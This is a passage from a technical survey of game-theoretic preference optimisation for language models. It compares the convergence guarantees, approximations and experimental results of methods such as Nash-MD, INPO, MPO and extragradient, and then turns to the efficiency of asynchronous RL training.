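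When a rubric score replaces the win rate, the judge awards one point for each of six criteria, such as relevance and correctness. Unlike a win rate, this score mostly doesn't depend on the opponent. If each response gets the same score in every round, every round has the same target, and the algorithm is ordinary reward maximisation carried out in stages. Nothing then moves it towards the equilibrium of a circular game. In the three-way vote, a fair scorer would give A, B and C equal marks, so no pair would pass the margin.

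A response's score may still depend a little on the other responses, because the judge scores all six together. In the Llama run, the teacher's responses didn't change, but their average score fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over three rounds while the model's own responses improved. Each round used different prompts, however, so harder prompts could also explain the fall.

**Large-margin pairs and a contrastive loss.** Practical training uses the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which treats the better response in each pair as certain to win, so its target is 1. The exact target, σ(r_t(y1) − r_t(y2)), is much lower. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, even when y1 wins every comparison and y2 loses every one. In the three-way vote, the win rates lie between one third and two thirds, so no target exceeds about 0.58.

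Rosset and colleagues raise the targets by multiplying both r_t and η by a constant c. The exact update doesn't change, because it depends only on r_t/η, but the largest target rises to σ(c), which is 0.993 for c = 5. At that value, a pair with a win-rate difference of 0.2 still has a target of only 0.73. A larger c would require more data for the same accuracy, so they discard pairs with small margins instead.

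Even then, the approximation removes the limit on the size of each step. With the exact target, the loss is lowest when y1 has gained a lead of (r_t(y1) − r_t(y2))/η in log-probability. If the target is 1 instead, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, however far it grows. The size of the step then depends on when training stops and on the optimiser's learning rate, and the guarantee that comes with a chosen η no longer applies.

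Tsai and colleagues set the rescaled coefficient cη to 0.1. With c = 5, the original η would be 0.02. If one response's win rate were 10 points higher than another's, a single round would then multiply its probability relative to the other's by 148. They didn't test other coefficients. They point out that a two-point gap on a rubric has no known relation to a gap in win rate.

**Reuse of earlier pairs.** Each round's training set includes up to 30 per cent of the previous round's pairs and 15 per cent of those from the round before, with their old scores. Those pairs contain responses from earlier policies, so the update is no longer a step against π_t alone. Keeping some old pairs may still help, for the same reason that fictitious play keeps old opponents.

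### Which replacements matter

Tsai and colleagues removed or changed parts of the procedure for Llama 3.1 8B. The untrained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.7 per cent against GPT-4o.

| Variant | Length-adjusted win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's response always counts as the better one | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
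| Only pairs in which the teacher's response scored higher | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

The run without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint. Compared with a run from the same checkpoint, it scored 9.9 points lower with length adjustment and 3.5 points lower without it.

The number of responses per prompt made little difference. Runs with one, three, five and seven responses reached 44.9, 46.0, 43.9 and 44.2 per cent, although the run with one response had only a tenth as many training pairs as the run with five. Raising the margin from one to five points cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but results stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 per cent. A clearer trend would be likely if large margins were essential to the approximation. However, all of these runs used some margin, and Rosset and colleagues found that filtering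 the pairs worked better than using all of them.

The ablations are less conclusive than they look in the table. Most of the differences appear only after the length adjustment, a statistical correction that nobody has validated for responses this long, and each figure comes from a single training run. The margin experiment used separate scripts and capped the number of training steps. Its run with the standard two-point margin reached only 37.7 per cent, compared with 43.9 for the full procedure in the table. That gap, which is due to the differences in implementation or to chance, is about as large as the effect of removing the teacher's responses.

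GPT-4o was also the teacher, the scorer, the opponent and the final judge. Language model judges tend to favour models trained on their own output, so part of the seven-point loss without teacher responses may come from the model resembling GPT-4o less. The gain over the untrained model fell from 13.6 points to 8.4 when Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring instead, but a weaker scorer would also have reduced the gain, and GPT-4o was still the final judge. Tsai and colleagues did not test how the method handles circular preferences, so their results support it as a way to improve a chat model but provide little evidence about whether it can solve games.

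### Making each round a single gradient step

Zhou and colleagues try to remove the inner problem altogether. Their loss uses a pair of responses y and y', whose probabilities it changes, and an opponent's response y'' from the current policy:

```
lead  =  log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]  −  log[π(y')/π_ref(y')]
loss  =  average of ( lead − [P(y ≻ y'') − P(y' ≻ y'')]/β )²
```

This is an online form of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which fits the difference in log-probability between two responses to a finite target. It is online because the current policy generates new responses at every step.

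Suppose that each response has its own adjustable parameter, that the algorithm draws y and y' uniformly from all responses, and that y'' stands for the whole current policy, so the comparisons are win rates. The gradient for response y is then proportional, apart from a constant shared by all responses, to

```
log π_t(y)  −  log π_ref(y)  −  P(y ≻ π_t)/β
```

With the right step size, one gradient step subtracts just enough of this quantity to produce the mirror descent update of the regularised game. That step completes the round, leaving no inner problem to solve. Zhou and colleagues also prove that single judgements can replace the win rates without biasing the gradient.

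At the start of a round, the gradient of Zhang and colleagues' inner loss has the same form as the single-step method's, except that its pairs come from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues then keep π_t as the opponent and starting point throughout the round, while the single-step method replaces it after the first step.

Rosset and colleagues argue for longer inner loops because a single gradient step may be too inaccurate to guarantee that the new policy beats the old one. Zhou and colleagues have the stronger argument for a table of independent parameters, where their single step is exact. A language model is harder because its responses share weights. Uniform sampling would also produce almost nothing but gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current policy at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely. The correct step size grows in proportion to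 the number of possible responses, so it is unusable for a language model, and they use an ordinary learning rate instead. Their method avoids the error of an unfinished inner loop but introduces errors in the step itself.

### The experiment on a 2-billion-parameter model

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B, using a second copy of the model, trained on preference data, as the judge. They ran each method for ten epochs on prompts from a safety dataset, with responses of at most 64 tokens. They then measured win rates against the reference policy on 100 test prompts, with ten responses per prompt.

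Nash-MD was run in two forms, one with the single-step loss and the other, Nash-MD-PG, with a policy gradient, which makes each sampled response more or less likely according to its score. The table shows the best checkpoint of each method and includes two related methods that help explain the gap.

| Method | Loss | Sampling of responses to train on | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
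| Nash-MD | Single-step | Temperature 2, ten likeliest tokens | 72.9% |
| Mirror descent | Single-step | Temperature 2, ten likeliest tokens | 72.8% |
| Online IPO 2 | Single-step | Temperature 1, all tokens | 66.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | Policy gradient | Temperature 1, all tokens | 55.2% |

In direct comparisons, Nash-MD beat Nash-MD-PG about 71 per cent of the time. The extragradient method in the paper's title did best, winning 77.4 per cent of the time against the reference policy. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points, though responses to the same prompt are not fully independent.

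Zhou and colleagues conclude that the comparison confirms the advantage of their loss over nested optimisation, but it doesn't test that claim cleanly because Nash-MD-PG also takes one gradient step before its opponent changes. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of step without varying the length of the inner loop. With a separate parameter for each response, a policy-gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to the response's current probability, so a good but rare response gains probability slowly. The exact update raises its log-probability as much as that of a common response with the same score.

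The two versions of Nash-MD also sample differently. Mirror descent and Online IPO 2 share a loss and an opponent but differ in sampling, and they are six points apart. Sampling could therefore account for about a third of the gap between the two versions of Nash-MD. The choice of opponent probably matters little, because Nash-MD, which plays against a blend of the current and reference policies, does no better than mirror descent, which plays against the current policy.

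That leaves about 12 points to be explained by the loss, the software and the learning rate. For Nash-MD-PG, Zhou and colleagues used a trainer from the open-source library TRL, after fixing a bug that made it sample from the wrong policy. For the single-step methods, they wrote their own trainers based on a different TRL trainer. An undiscovered bug is possible, but the learning rate seems a more likely problem. All methods used the same learning rate, and Nash-MD-PG stayed between 52 and 55 per cent in all ten epochs, while Nash-MD climbed from 57 to 73. This flat line looks more like a model that is barely learning than one whose errors build up from round to round, which would be expected to make some early progress and then decline.

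Their simulations with ten possible responses and exact win rates avoid the problems of sampling and software. Nash-MD-PG converged only with a large β, while single-step Nash-MD converged quickly in all the cases shown, though not all the way to equilibrium. The policy-gradient form therefore has a weakness when both methods use the same step size. How much this matters for language models is uncertain without a run in which both methods have the same sampling and a well-chosen learning rate.

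### When the inner problem is solved too well

More accurate training helps only if the exact solution is a good next policy. In the three-way vote, the exact best response to "always A" is "always C", which has an exploitability of 1/6, no better than the policy it replaces. If training stops when the policy answers A and C equally often, its exploitability is only 1/12. Training further, until the policy always answers C, improves its results against "always A" but makes it do worse against the next opponent.

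Fictitious play and double oracle can use exact best responses because they keep older policies and mix them. An algorithm that keeps only its newest model has no older policies to mix, so Zhang and colleagues add the η penalty. If η is very small, the mirror descent update approaches a best response, and the penalty no longer makes up for the lack of mixing.

Nan and colleagues tested smaller values of η with INPO on Llama 3 8B, using three training runs of three rounds each at every setting. At η = 0.0075, the average length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 53.7 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the untrained model. It fell to 46.3 per cent when η was about 0.0019 and to 30.2 per cent when η was about 0.0009. In every run at the smallest η, the model ended below the untrained one on all four of their measures. They also reduced β, which left the trained policy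 freer to move away from the reference policy.

The exact updates at these settings change the policy drastically. If one response's win rate is one percentage point higher than another's, the update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 3.8 at η = 0.0075, and by about 43,000 at the smallest η. The judge's errors are easily larger than one point, so a policy trained this way may overfit to them as much as to its opponent.

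The paper's own method, DENPO, reached 58.3 per cent with the same smallest η. Its loss includes a term that raises the probability of the current policy's responses, which keeps the next policy closer to the current one. DENPO also trains an adversary to find weaknesses that ordinary sampling would miss, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes prevented the collapse.

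## Guarantees that hold for an average of past models

The error bounds for plain mirror descent and fictitious play apply to an even mixture of all the policies in a run. A developer would normally release the newest policy, which can get worse while the mixture gets better.

### How the newest policy circles the equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is a preference game if a tie counts as half a win, and at equilibrium each response has probability one third. If the current policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), then rock wins 45 per cent of comparisons against it, paper 65 and scissors 40. With β = 0 and η = 1, mirror descent multiplies these probabilities by e^0.45, e^0.65 and e^0.40 and rescales them, which gives about (0.473, 0.347, 0.180). The policy has moved towards paper, as it should against an opponent that favours rock, but the KL divergence of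 the equilibrium from the policy has risen from 0.070 to 0.075.

Further updates continue the pattern:

| Updates | Newest policy: rock, paper, scissors (%) | KL divergence from equilibrium | Best opponent's win rate against newest policy | Best opponent's win rate against average of earlier policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 30, 20 | 0.070 | 65% | – |
| 1 | 47, 35, 18 | 0.075 | 65% | 65% |
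| 6 | 23, 56, 21 | 0.107 | 67% | 61% |
| 12 | 13, 32, 55 | 0.159 | 61% | 59% |
| 18 | 41, 9, 50 | 0.222 | 70% | 56% |
| 24 | 69, 19, 11 | 0.301 | 79% | 52% |

In 24 updates the policy circles the equilibrium once and ends up farther from it than it started. Smaller steps slow this outward drift but don't stop it. Near the equilibrium, a loop takes about 220 rounds at η = 10 and leaves the policy about 10 per cent farther away than when the loop began.

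The cause is visible in the update itself. Written in logarithms, it is

```
log π_{t+1}(y)  =  log π_t(y)  +  P(y ≻ π_t)/η  −  log Z_t
```

where Z_t, the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, is the average of exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η) over responses from π_t. The equilibrium policy wins exactly half its comparisons against any policy in this game, so averaging the equation over its responses gives

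```
KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1})  =  KL(π* ‖ π_t)  +  log Z_t  −  1/(2η)
```

A policy also wins exactly half its comparisons against itself. Since the exponential function is convex, the average of exp(win rate/η) is at least exp(1/(2η)), so log Z_t is at least 1/(2η). The distance therefore grows in every round unless all responses have the same win rate.

The same equation proves that the average improves. Add it up over T rounds for any one response y. The final log-probability cannot exceed zero, and log Z_t is at most 1/(2η) + 1/(8η²) because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives the earlier bound, D/(αT) + α/8, for an opponent that always answers y:

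```
average over t of P(y ≻ π_t)  −  1/2   ≤   η · log(1/π_1(y)) / T  +  1/(8η)
```

The left side is y's advantage over the even mixture of π_1, ..., π_T. Since y could be any response, the inequality limits every opponent's advantage over the mixture, but not over π_T alone.

A similar result holds for zero-sum games in which the players have different roles, such as attacker and defender. The most the players could gain in total by deviating from their average strategies is (R_1 + R_2)/T, where R_1 and R_2 are the two players' total regrets over T rounds (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024, *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*).

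Circling also occurs with neural networks. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that standard deep reinforcement learning methods failed to settle in Kuhn poker, a card game with a three-card deck. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites a proof that the policies produced by multiplicative weights, the algorithm behind mirror descent, can be formally chaotic.

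Circling requires circular preferences, however. If one response beats every other, mirror descent with small enough steps moves towards it and stays there. Judges' preferences over whole language models may or may not be circular. Zhou and colleagues call their judge non-transitive because one model beat another head to head despite doing worse against the reference policy. That result conflicts with a simple scoring model, but it isn't a circle. The reference policy and the best checkpoints of their six methods can be ranked so that each beats all those below it.

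### What a mixture of past models costs

Several papers reject the average of past models as impractical for language models. Wang and colleagues describe the storage and inference it requires as prohibitive, and Zhou and colleagues object to storing all the past models and running forward passes through them.

Storage is a weak objection. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 400 checkpoints take up 6.4 TB, which fits on a few ordinary drives. The objection about forward passes is mostly mistaken, because the mixture generates each response with one randomly drawn checkpoint and so takes as much computation as a single model. Computing the mixture's exact probability for the next token would require running every model.

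Serving the models is harder. A processor with 80 GB of memory can hold four of them and still have enough memory left to run them, so keeping all 400 ready takes 100 processors. Text generation is also most efficient when many requests share each read of a model's weights, but a mixture spreads requests over many models. A service with 25,600 simultaneous requests could still give each model a batch of 64, but a small service would leave most of its hardware idle.

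Storing past models as adapters takes much less memory. A typical LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 42 million weights and takes 84 MB. Four hundred of them take 34 GB, so they fit on one 80 GB processor with the base model. This requires every round to train the same adapter and leave the base model unchanged.

The mixture may not need every checkpoint. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the best opponent wins 52.3 per cent of comparisons against the average of the first 24 policies, and 52.2 per cent against an even mixture of four of them, taken at updates 0, 6, 12 and 18.

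A stronger objection is that if a run improves steadily, the mixture in the theorem performs worse than the final model, because it includes the untrained model and excludes the newest one. In the three-round Llama run of Tsai and colleagues, the mixture would have a length-adjusted win rate of roughly 38 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the final model. Users would also get answers of uneven quality, and safety testing would have to cover every model in the mixture.

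Game solvers sometimes train another network to imitate the average of past models, but Liu and colleagues point out that this adds its own approximation error. For a language model, this training would need little new data, because each round's rollouts come from that round's policy, so equal numbers from every round form a sample from the average. Supervised training on those rollouts would produce a single model that approximates the average.

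### Why averaging the weights is different

Averaging the models' weights takes fewer resources and also leaves only one model to serve, but it generally gives a different policy because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a network that multiplies two weights together outputs 1 with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but 0 with their average, (0, 0).

Even when each response has its own adjustable log-probability, averaging the weights of two policies gives the geometric mean of their probabilities instead of the arithmetic mean. Suppose one policy plays rock and paper equally often, another plays paper and scissors equally often, and each gives its remaining move a probability of one in a million. An equal mixture of the two plays 25 per cent rock, 50 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors. Averaging their log-probabilities gives a policy that plays paper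 99.7 per cent of the time and so almost always loses to scissors.

A model with averaged weights differs little from a mixture of the checkpoints when the checkpoints are close together, because small changes in the weights change the output almost in proportion. Munos and colleagues rely on this in Nash-EMA, a method inspired by fictitious play. The opponent is a model whose weights are an exponential moving average of past weights. They describe this model as a first-order approximation of a mixture of policies.

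One test of weight averaging used a summarisation task with PaLM 2 as the judge. With a decay of 0.9995 per step, which averages over roughly the last 2,000 steps, the averaged model beat the newest one in 66 per cent of comparisons. With a decay of 0.999, it won only 48 per cent. Averaged weights can produce a good model, but these comparisons don't measure how much the strongest opponent could gain against it.

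### Pulling the policy towards a fixed reference

Other methods try to make the newest policy itself converge. Nash-MD does this with the blend of current and reference policies described earlier:

```
blend:    π'(y)       ∝  π_t(y)^(1 − β/η) · π_ref(y)^(β/η)
update:   π_{t+1}(y)  ∝  π'(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π') / η )
```

The blend moves the policy towards the reference before each update, which counteracts the outward drift. With β = 0.1, η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, one Nash-MD step from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) gives about (0.459, 0.348, 0.193). The KL divergence falls from 0.070 to 0.061, whereas the plain update raised it to 0.075.

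Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

```
KL(π*_β ‖ π_{t+1})  ≤  (1 − β/η) · KL(π*_β ‖ π_t)  +  2/η²
```

where π*_β is the regularised equilibrium. With a constant η, the divergence shrinks quickly until the two terms balance, at a level of up to 2/(βη). This would explain why Nash-MD stopped short of equilibrium in the simulations of Zhou and colleagues. If η grows as β(t + 2)/2, so that the steps become smaller, the bound falls to 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T rounds.

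The bound falls slowly when β is small. A KL divergence of 0.005 guarantees that any opponent's win rate against the final policy is within five percentage points of its win rate against the regularised equilibrium. With β = 0.1, the bound takes 160,000 rounds to fall to 0.005.

Generating the opponent's responses also requires two models. Blending them exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so in practice the method blends the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different policy.

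INPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the same blend as its starting point but plays against the current policy:

```
π_{t+1}(y)  ∝  π_t(y)^(1 − β/η) · π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp( P(y ≻ π_t) / η )
```

It doesn't need responses from a blend, and it converges at the same rate, with a bound of 32C²/(β²(T + 1)). Here C is the larger of 1 and Bβ, and B is an assumed upper limit on the absolute value of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for any response y during training. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption and that it isn't easy to guarantee.

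The objection doesn't matter for exact updates that start at the reference policy with η at least as large as β. One response's lead over another is how much more log-probability it has gained since the start. Each update replaces this lead with a weighted average of the old lead and the difference in the two responses' win rates divided by β. The second term is at most 1/β and the lead starts at zero, so the lead never exceeds 1/β. The assumption then holds with B = 1/β, and C equals 1. In a trained network, nothing enforces this limit, particularly for responses that never appear in the training samples, so the objection still matters there.

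Munos and colleagues cite another analysis of this update, in which the speed depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response. With 10^510 possible responses, that probability is at most 10^−510. The two analyses give very different guarantees for the same algorithm, so a poor bound may be due more to the proof than to the algorithm.

Both methods converge to the regularised equilibrium, which some opponents can beat more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors with a reference policy of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and β = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.326, 0.386, 0.288), and scissors wins 53 per cent of comparisons against it. A smaller β reduces this bias but also weakens the regularisation that stops the circling. With a uniform reference policy and the best η for each β, regularised mirror descent takes about 41 rounds to reduce a small error tenfold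 at β = 0.1 and about 3,800 rounds at β = 0.01.

Wang and colleagues consider the bias a serious flaw because the regularised game misrepresents human preferences. But the penalty also protects against errors in the judge, and INPO performed slightly worse when Zhang and colleagues removed it. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 42.6 to 41.6 per cent, and its score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 37.8 to 36.5.

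### Magnetic Preference Optimization and its moving reference

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) tries to get the stability of the penalty without the bias by moving the reference policy:

```
repeat
    take T_k steps towards the equilibrium of the game
        regularised around π_ref
    π_ref  ←  current policy
```

Within each stage, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step (*linear convergence*). Wang and colleagues prove that each regularised equilibrium is closer to an equilibrium of the original game than the one before, unless the sequence has already reached one. In the example above, a second stage that starts from (0.326, 0.386, 0.288) leads to about (0.316, 0.346, 0.338), and the best opponent's win rate falls from 53 to 51.5 per cent. Each further stage cuts the remaining distance to about a third.

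The linear rate applies to a single stage, and the overall rate is less clear. Zhou and colleagues list MPO as reaching the original equilibrium only eventually, with no finite bound. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, give it a bound of order 1/ε² steps to reach a duality gap of ε.

The update interval T_k is also a compromise. The theory assumes that each stage gets close to its equilibrium before the reference changes, but it is hard to tell when a language model is that close. Wang and colleagues therefore update the reference after a fixed number of steps.

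Their practical algorithm contains a more important change. It draws the opponent's responses from π_ref, so the opponent also stays fixed throughout a stage. The policy then approaches the best response to that opponent under the KL penalty, not the equilibrium of the regularised game. That best response is

```
π(y)  ∝  π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π_ref) / β )
```

which is exactly one step of plain mirror descent with η = β. If every stage runs to completion, the practical algorithm is plain mirror descent, and its newest policy circles in rock-paper-scissors. At β = 0.2, one of the values in their experiments, a policy near the equilibrium would end each stage about 76 per cent farther away. Stopping a stage early makes the step shorter but still moves the policy outward. The proof of convergence therefore doesn't cover the version that Wang and colleagues ran on language models.

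That version did improve the models. In the safety experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for three rounds on two sets of prompts, using a second Gemma model as the judge. A separate cost model then scored how harmful the responses were, and GPT-4o compared them with those of the starting model.

| Model | Harm score, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Harm score, HH-Harmless prompts | Wins against starting model (GPT-4o) |
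|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| After round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% |
| After round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% |
| After round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% |

Lower harm scores are better. Many of the comparisons were ties, including 54 per cent of those for the model without self-play. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained against one fixed opponent overfits to it. They also report that keeping the reference policy fixed gave clearly worse results than updating it, and attribute this to the bias of the regularised equilibrium.

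A simpler explanation is that a moving reference weakens the total penalty. If win rates stayed the same in every round, three completed rounds at β = 0.2 would change the policy exactly as much as one round at β = 0.067. A run with a fixed reference and this lower β would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

Over four rounds with Llama 3 8B, the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six general benchmarks, rose only slightly, from 33.2 to 34.0. Steady gains like these suggest that the judge mostly preferred later models to earlier ones. They don't test how the method handles circular preferences.

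### Looking one step ahead

EGPO, the extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues, follows each trial update with a real one:

```
trial:    π'(y)       ∝  π_t(y)^(1 − β/η) · π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp( P(y ≻ π_t) / η )
update:   π_{t+1}(y)  ∝  π_t(y)^(1 − β/η) · π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp( P(y ≻ π')  / η )
```

This can stop the circling even when β = 0. If the current policy is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and η = 1, the trial policy is (0.473, 0.347, 0.180), the same as the result of the plain update. Rock, paper and scissors win about 42, 65 and 44 per cent of comparisons against it, and the real update gives (0.462, 0.349, 0.189). The KL divergence falls from 0.070 to 0.065 because the trial policy beats the current one. The current policy's average score in the real update is therefore below one half, and for small steps this shortfall is about twice the outward drift.

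Optimistic methods avoid most of the cost of the trial update by predicting the next win rates from the last two:

```
π_{t+1}(y)  ∝  π_t(y) · exp( [ 2·P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}) ] / η )
```

Optimistic methods need only one new set of win rates per round, but they must store the previous set or the previous opponent. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors with η = 1, the optimistic update shrinks the error by about 4.7 per cent per round and the extragradient update by about 3.9 per cent. Reducing the error tenfold takes 48 optimistic rounds, which need 48 sets of win rates, or 58 extragradient updates, which need 116.

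Chen and colleagues prove that the newest policy of the optimistic method converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial "burn-in" phase. The result requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response a positive probability. Every response then wins exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. This condition is not realistic for a language model, because the possible responses include strings of gibberish.

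The guaranteed convergence is also extremely slow, because the proven rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With a million responses, that probability is at most one in a million, so its cube is at most 10^−18. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose, but they also cite a proof that the newest policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under optimistic methods, even with two options per player. This is compatible with a linear rate, because the rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

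Their experiments used small games, with 10 options and separate parameters, and larger games, with 100 options and a neural network. The optimistic method converged linearly in all the small games and did better than the other methods in the larger ones. Three methods with inner loops, including MPO, failed to converge with ten inner steps per round, even though they took three to ten times as long to run. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test on a language model.

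*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) extends linear convergence to harmonic games with more than two players. Harmonic games are games of strategic conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors. The result also covers an extragradient method, but it doesn't apply to every game an alignment researcher might set up.

### What each guarantee covers

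In the table, T is the number of rounds and ε is the duality gap. The bounds of order 1/ε, 1/ε² and log(1/ε) leave out constants and, in some cases, logarithmic factors.

| Method | Policy covered | Equilibrium reached | Bound | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, β = 0 | Average | Original | Order 1/ε² rounds | A mixture of past models |
| Optimistic mirror descent, general preference games | Average | Original | Order 1/ε rounds | A mixture of past models |
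| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | Newest | Regularised | KL ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)) | Two models to generate opponent's responses |
| INPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Newest | Regularised | KL ≤ 32/(β²(T + 1)) if C = 1 | Limit on movement from the reference |
| MPO in theory (Wang and colleagues) | Newest | Original | Linear in each stage, order 1/ε² overall according to Chen and colleagues | Solving a series of games |
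| Extragradient (Zhou and colleagues) | Newest | Regularised | Linear | Two updates per step |
| Extragradient, even reference and small β | Newest | Original | Order 1/ε updates | Two updates per step, no useful reference policy |
| Optimistic (Chen and colleagues) | Newest | Original | Order log(1/ε) rounds after burn-in | Every response must have positive equilibrium probability |

The extragradient method can reach the original equilibrium with a finite bound, but only if the reference policy gives all possible responses equal probability. This guarantee is useful for small games, but such a reference policy can't keep a language model close to sensible text, which is the main reason to use one in training.

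A weaker guarantee, *best-iterate convergence*, means that at least one policy in the run is close to equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove it for a policy-gradient method in games with hidden information. The guarantee doesn't identify which policy is close, so a developer would still need a way to measure exploitability to find it.

### The extragradient bound in numbers

Linear convergence sounds fast, but its speed depends on the constant. With α = 1/η as before, the theorem of Zhou and colleagues requires

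```
α  ≤  1 / (β + 2|Y| + 1)
```

where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With exact win rates, each update then multiplies the bound on the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by 1 − αβ.

With a million possible responses and β = 0.1, the largest permitted α is about 5 × 10^−7, so each update reduces the bound by a fraction of 5 × 10^−8. A tenfold reduction takes ln(10)/(5 × 10^−8), or about 46 million updates, each with a trial step and a real one. At one second per update, this would take about a year and a half, and a language model has far more than a million possible responses. Practical runs use far larger steps and far fewer updates, so the theorem doesn't describe them.

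The method is probably much faster than this, because the factor |Y| comes from Zhou and colleagues' analysis rather than from the extragradient update. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) introduced the update that Zhou and colleagues simplify in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*. They proved that it converges linearly with a step size of order 1/(β + largest payoff), a limit that doesn't depend on the number of responses. Since win rates are at most 1, reducing the error tenfold at β = 0.1 takes about 25 updates, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

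Their analysis does cover noisy win rates, which the exact theory leaves out. Noise of variance σ² adds a term of 4σ² · log(3|Y|)/β to the bound, however many updates the algorithm makes. If each win rate comes from a single comparison, σ² can be as large as 1/4. At that value, with a million responses and β = 0.1, the extra term is about 149. The KL divergence at the start is at most 1/β = 10, so the bound allows the policy to end up much farther from equilibrium than it began. Reducing the extra term to 0.1 would take about 1,500 comparisons for each response at every step.

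## Waiting, stale data and memory when several models train

The convergence results above count updates but don't include the time each update waits for data. Training runs spend much of their time waiting, and when two players are learning, each may also have to wait for the other. Training on slightly old data removes most of this waiting. Measurements of how much the older data harms training come from runs with a single learner, so applying them to games is partly inference.

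### How the longest response holds up a batch

In *synchronous* training, each step of writing, judging and updating must finish before the next one starts. Here is one such step, with # for writing and dots for waiting:

```
short response     ##..............................|              |
average response   ####............................| judge, train | next batch
longest response   ################################|              |
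```

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the waiting in a run on maths problems. At step 100, the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the average one 3,536, so a processor slot that wrote one average response was idle for 88.5 per cent of the generation phase. The idle share was about 74 per cent at step 20 and rose because the model learned to write longer answers.

A system could start more responses than it needs and discard the unfinished ones once it has enough. This keeps the processors busy but biases the training data towards short answers. GRPO learns most when some responses to a prompt succeed and others fail. Hu and colleagues found that scores varied most on problems the model solved about half the time, and that responses to these problems were about a quarter longer than responses to the easiest ones. Discarding slow responses would therefore remove some of the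 most useful data.

### Overlapping generation and training

*Asynchronous* training runs generation and training at the same time, usually on separate processors:

```
generators  | π1 writes batch 1 | π1 writes batch 2 | π2 writes batch 3 | π3 writes batch 4 |
trainer     |                   | batch 1: π1 → π2  | batch 2: π2 → π3  | batch 3: π3 → π4  |
```

The second update changes π2 using responses that π1 generated, so its data have a *staleness* of one update. If the two stages take equally long, neither waits for the other. But each batch is still delayed by its longest response, so many systems let the trainer start as soon as enough responses are ready, whichever batch they belong to.

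Such a system needs a rule for handling responses that are unfinished when new weights arrive. *Partial rollout* systems pause them and continue with the new weights. The new model must first reprocess the text so far, because the stored intermediate results were computed with the old weights, and the finished response contains text from two or more policies. DORA instead runs several versions of the model side by side, and each response finishes under the version that started it. A bound K limits how many versions old a response can be when the trainer uses it.

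With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 H800 processors, DORA handled 34,135 tokens per second, 2.12 times the synchronous rate and 1.11 times the rate of partial rollouts. Generation alone ran up to 8.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because training still takes time. If generation took 60 per cent of a synchronous step, making it 8.2 times faster would speed up the whole step by a factor of only 2.1.

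Asynchronous training can also slow generation. When Hu and colleagues switched off the scheduler that moves processors from old model versions to new ones, generation with a 560-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training. Processors assigned to an old version were left with only a few slow responses each.

A smaller system achieved a similar gain. In *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on eight A100 processors and processed 1.96 to 2.25 times as many responses per second as with synchronous training. The model learns to match the token probabilities that a copy of it produces after seeing the solution. This is not reinforcement learning, but it uses the same loop of generation and training. Part of the gain came from larger batches rather than from overlapping generation with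 training, because each asynchronous generator wrote 32 responses at a time and each synchronous one wrote four.

### What stale data cost

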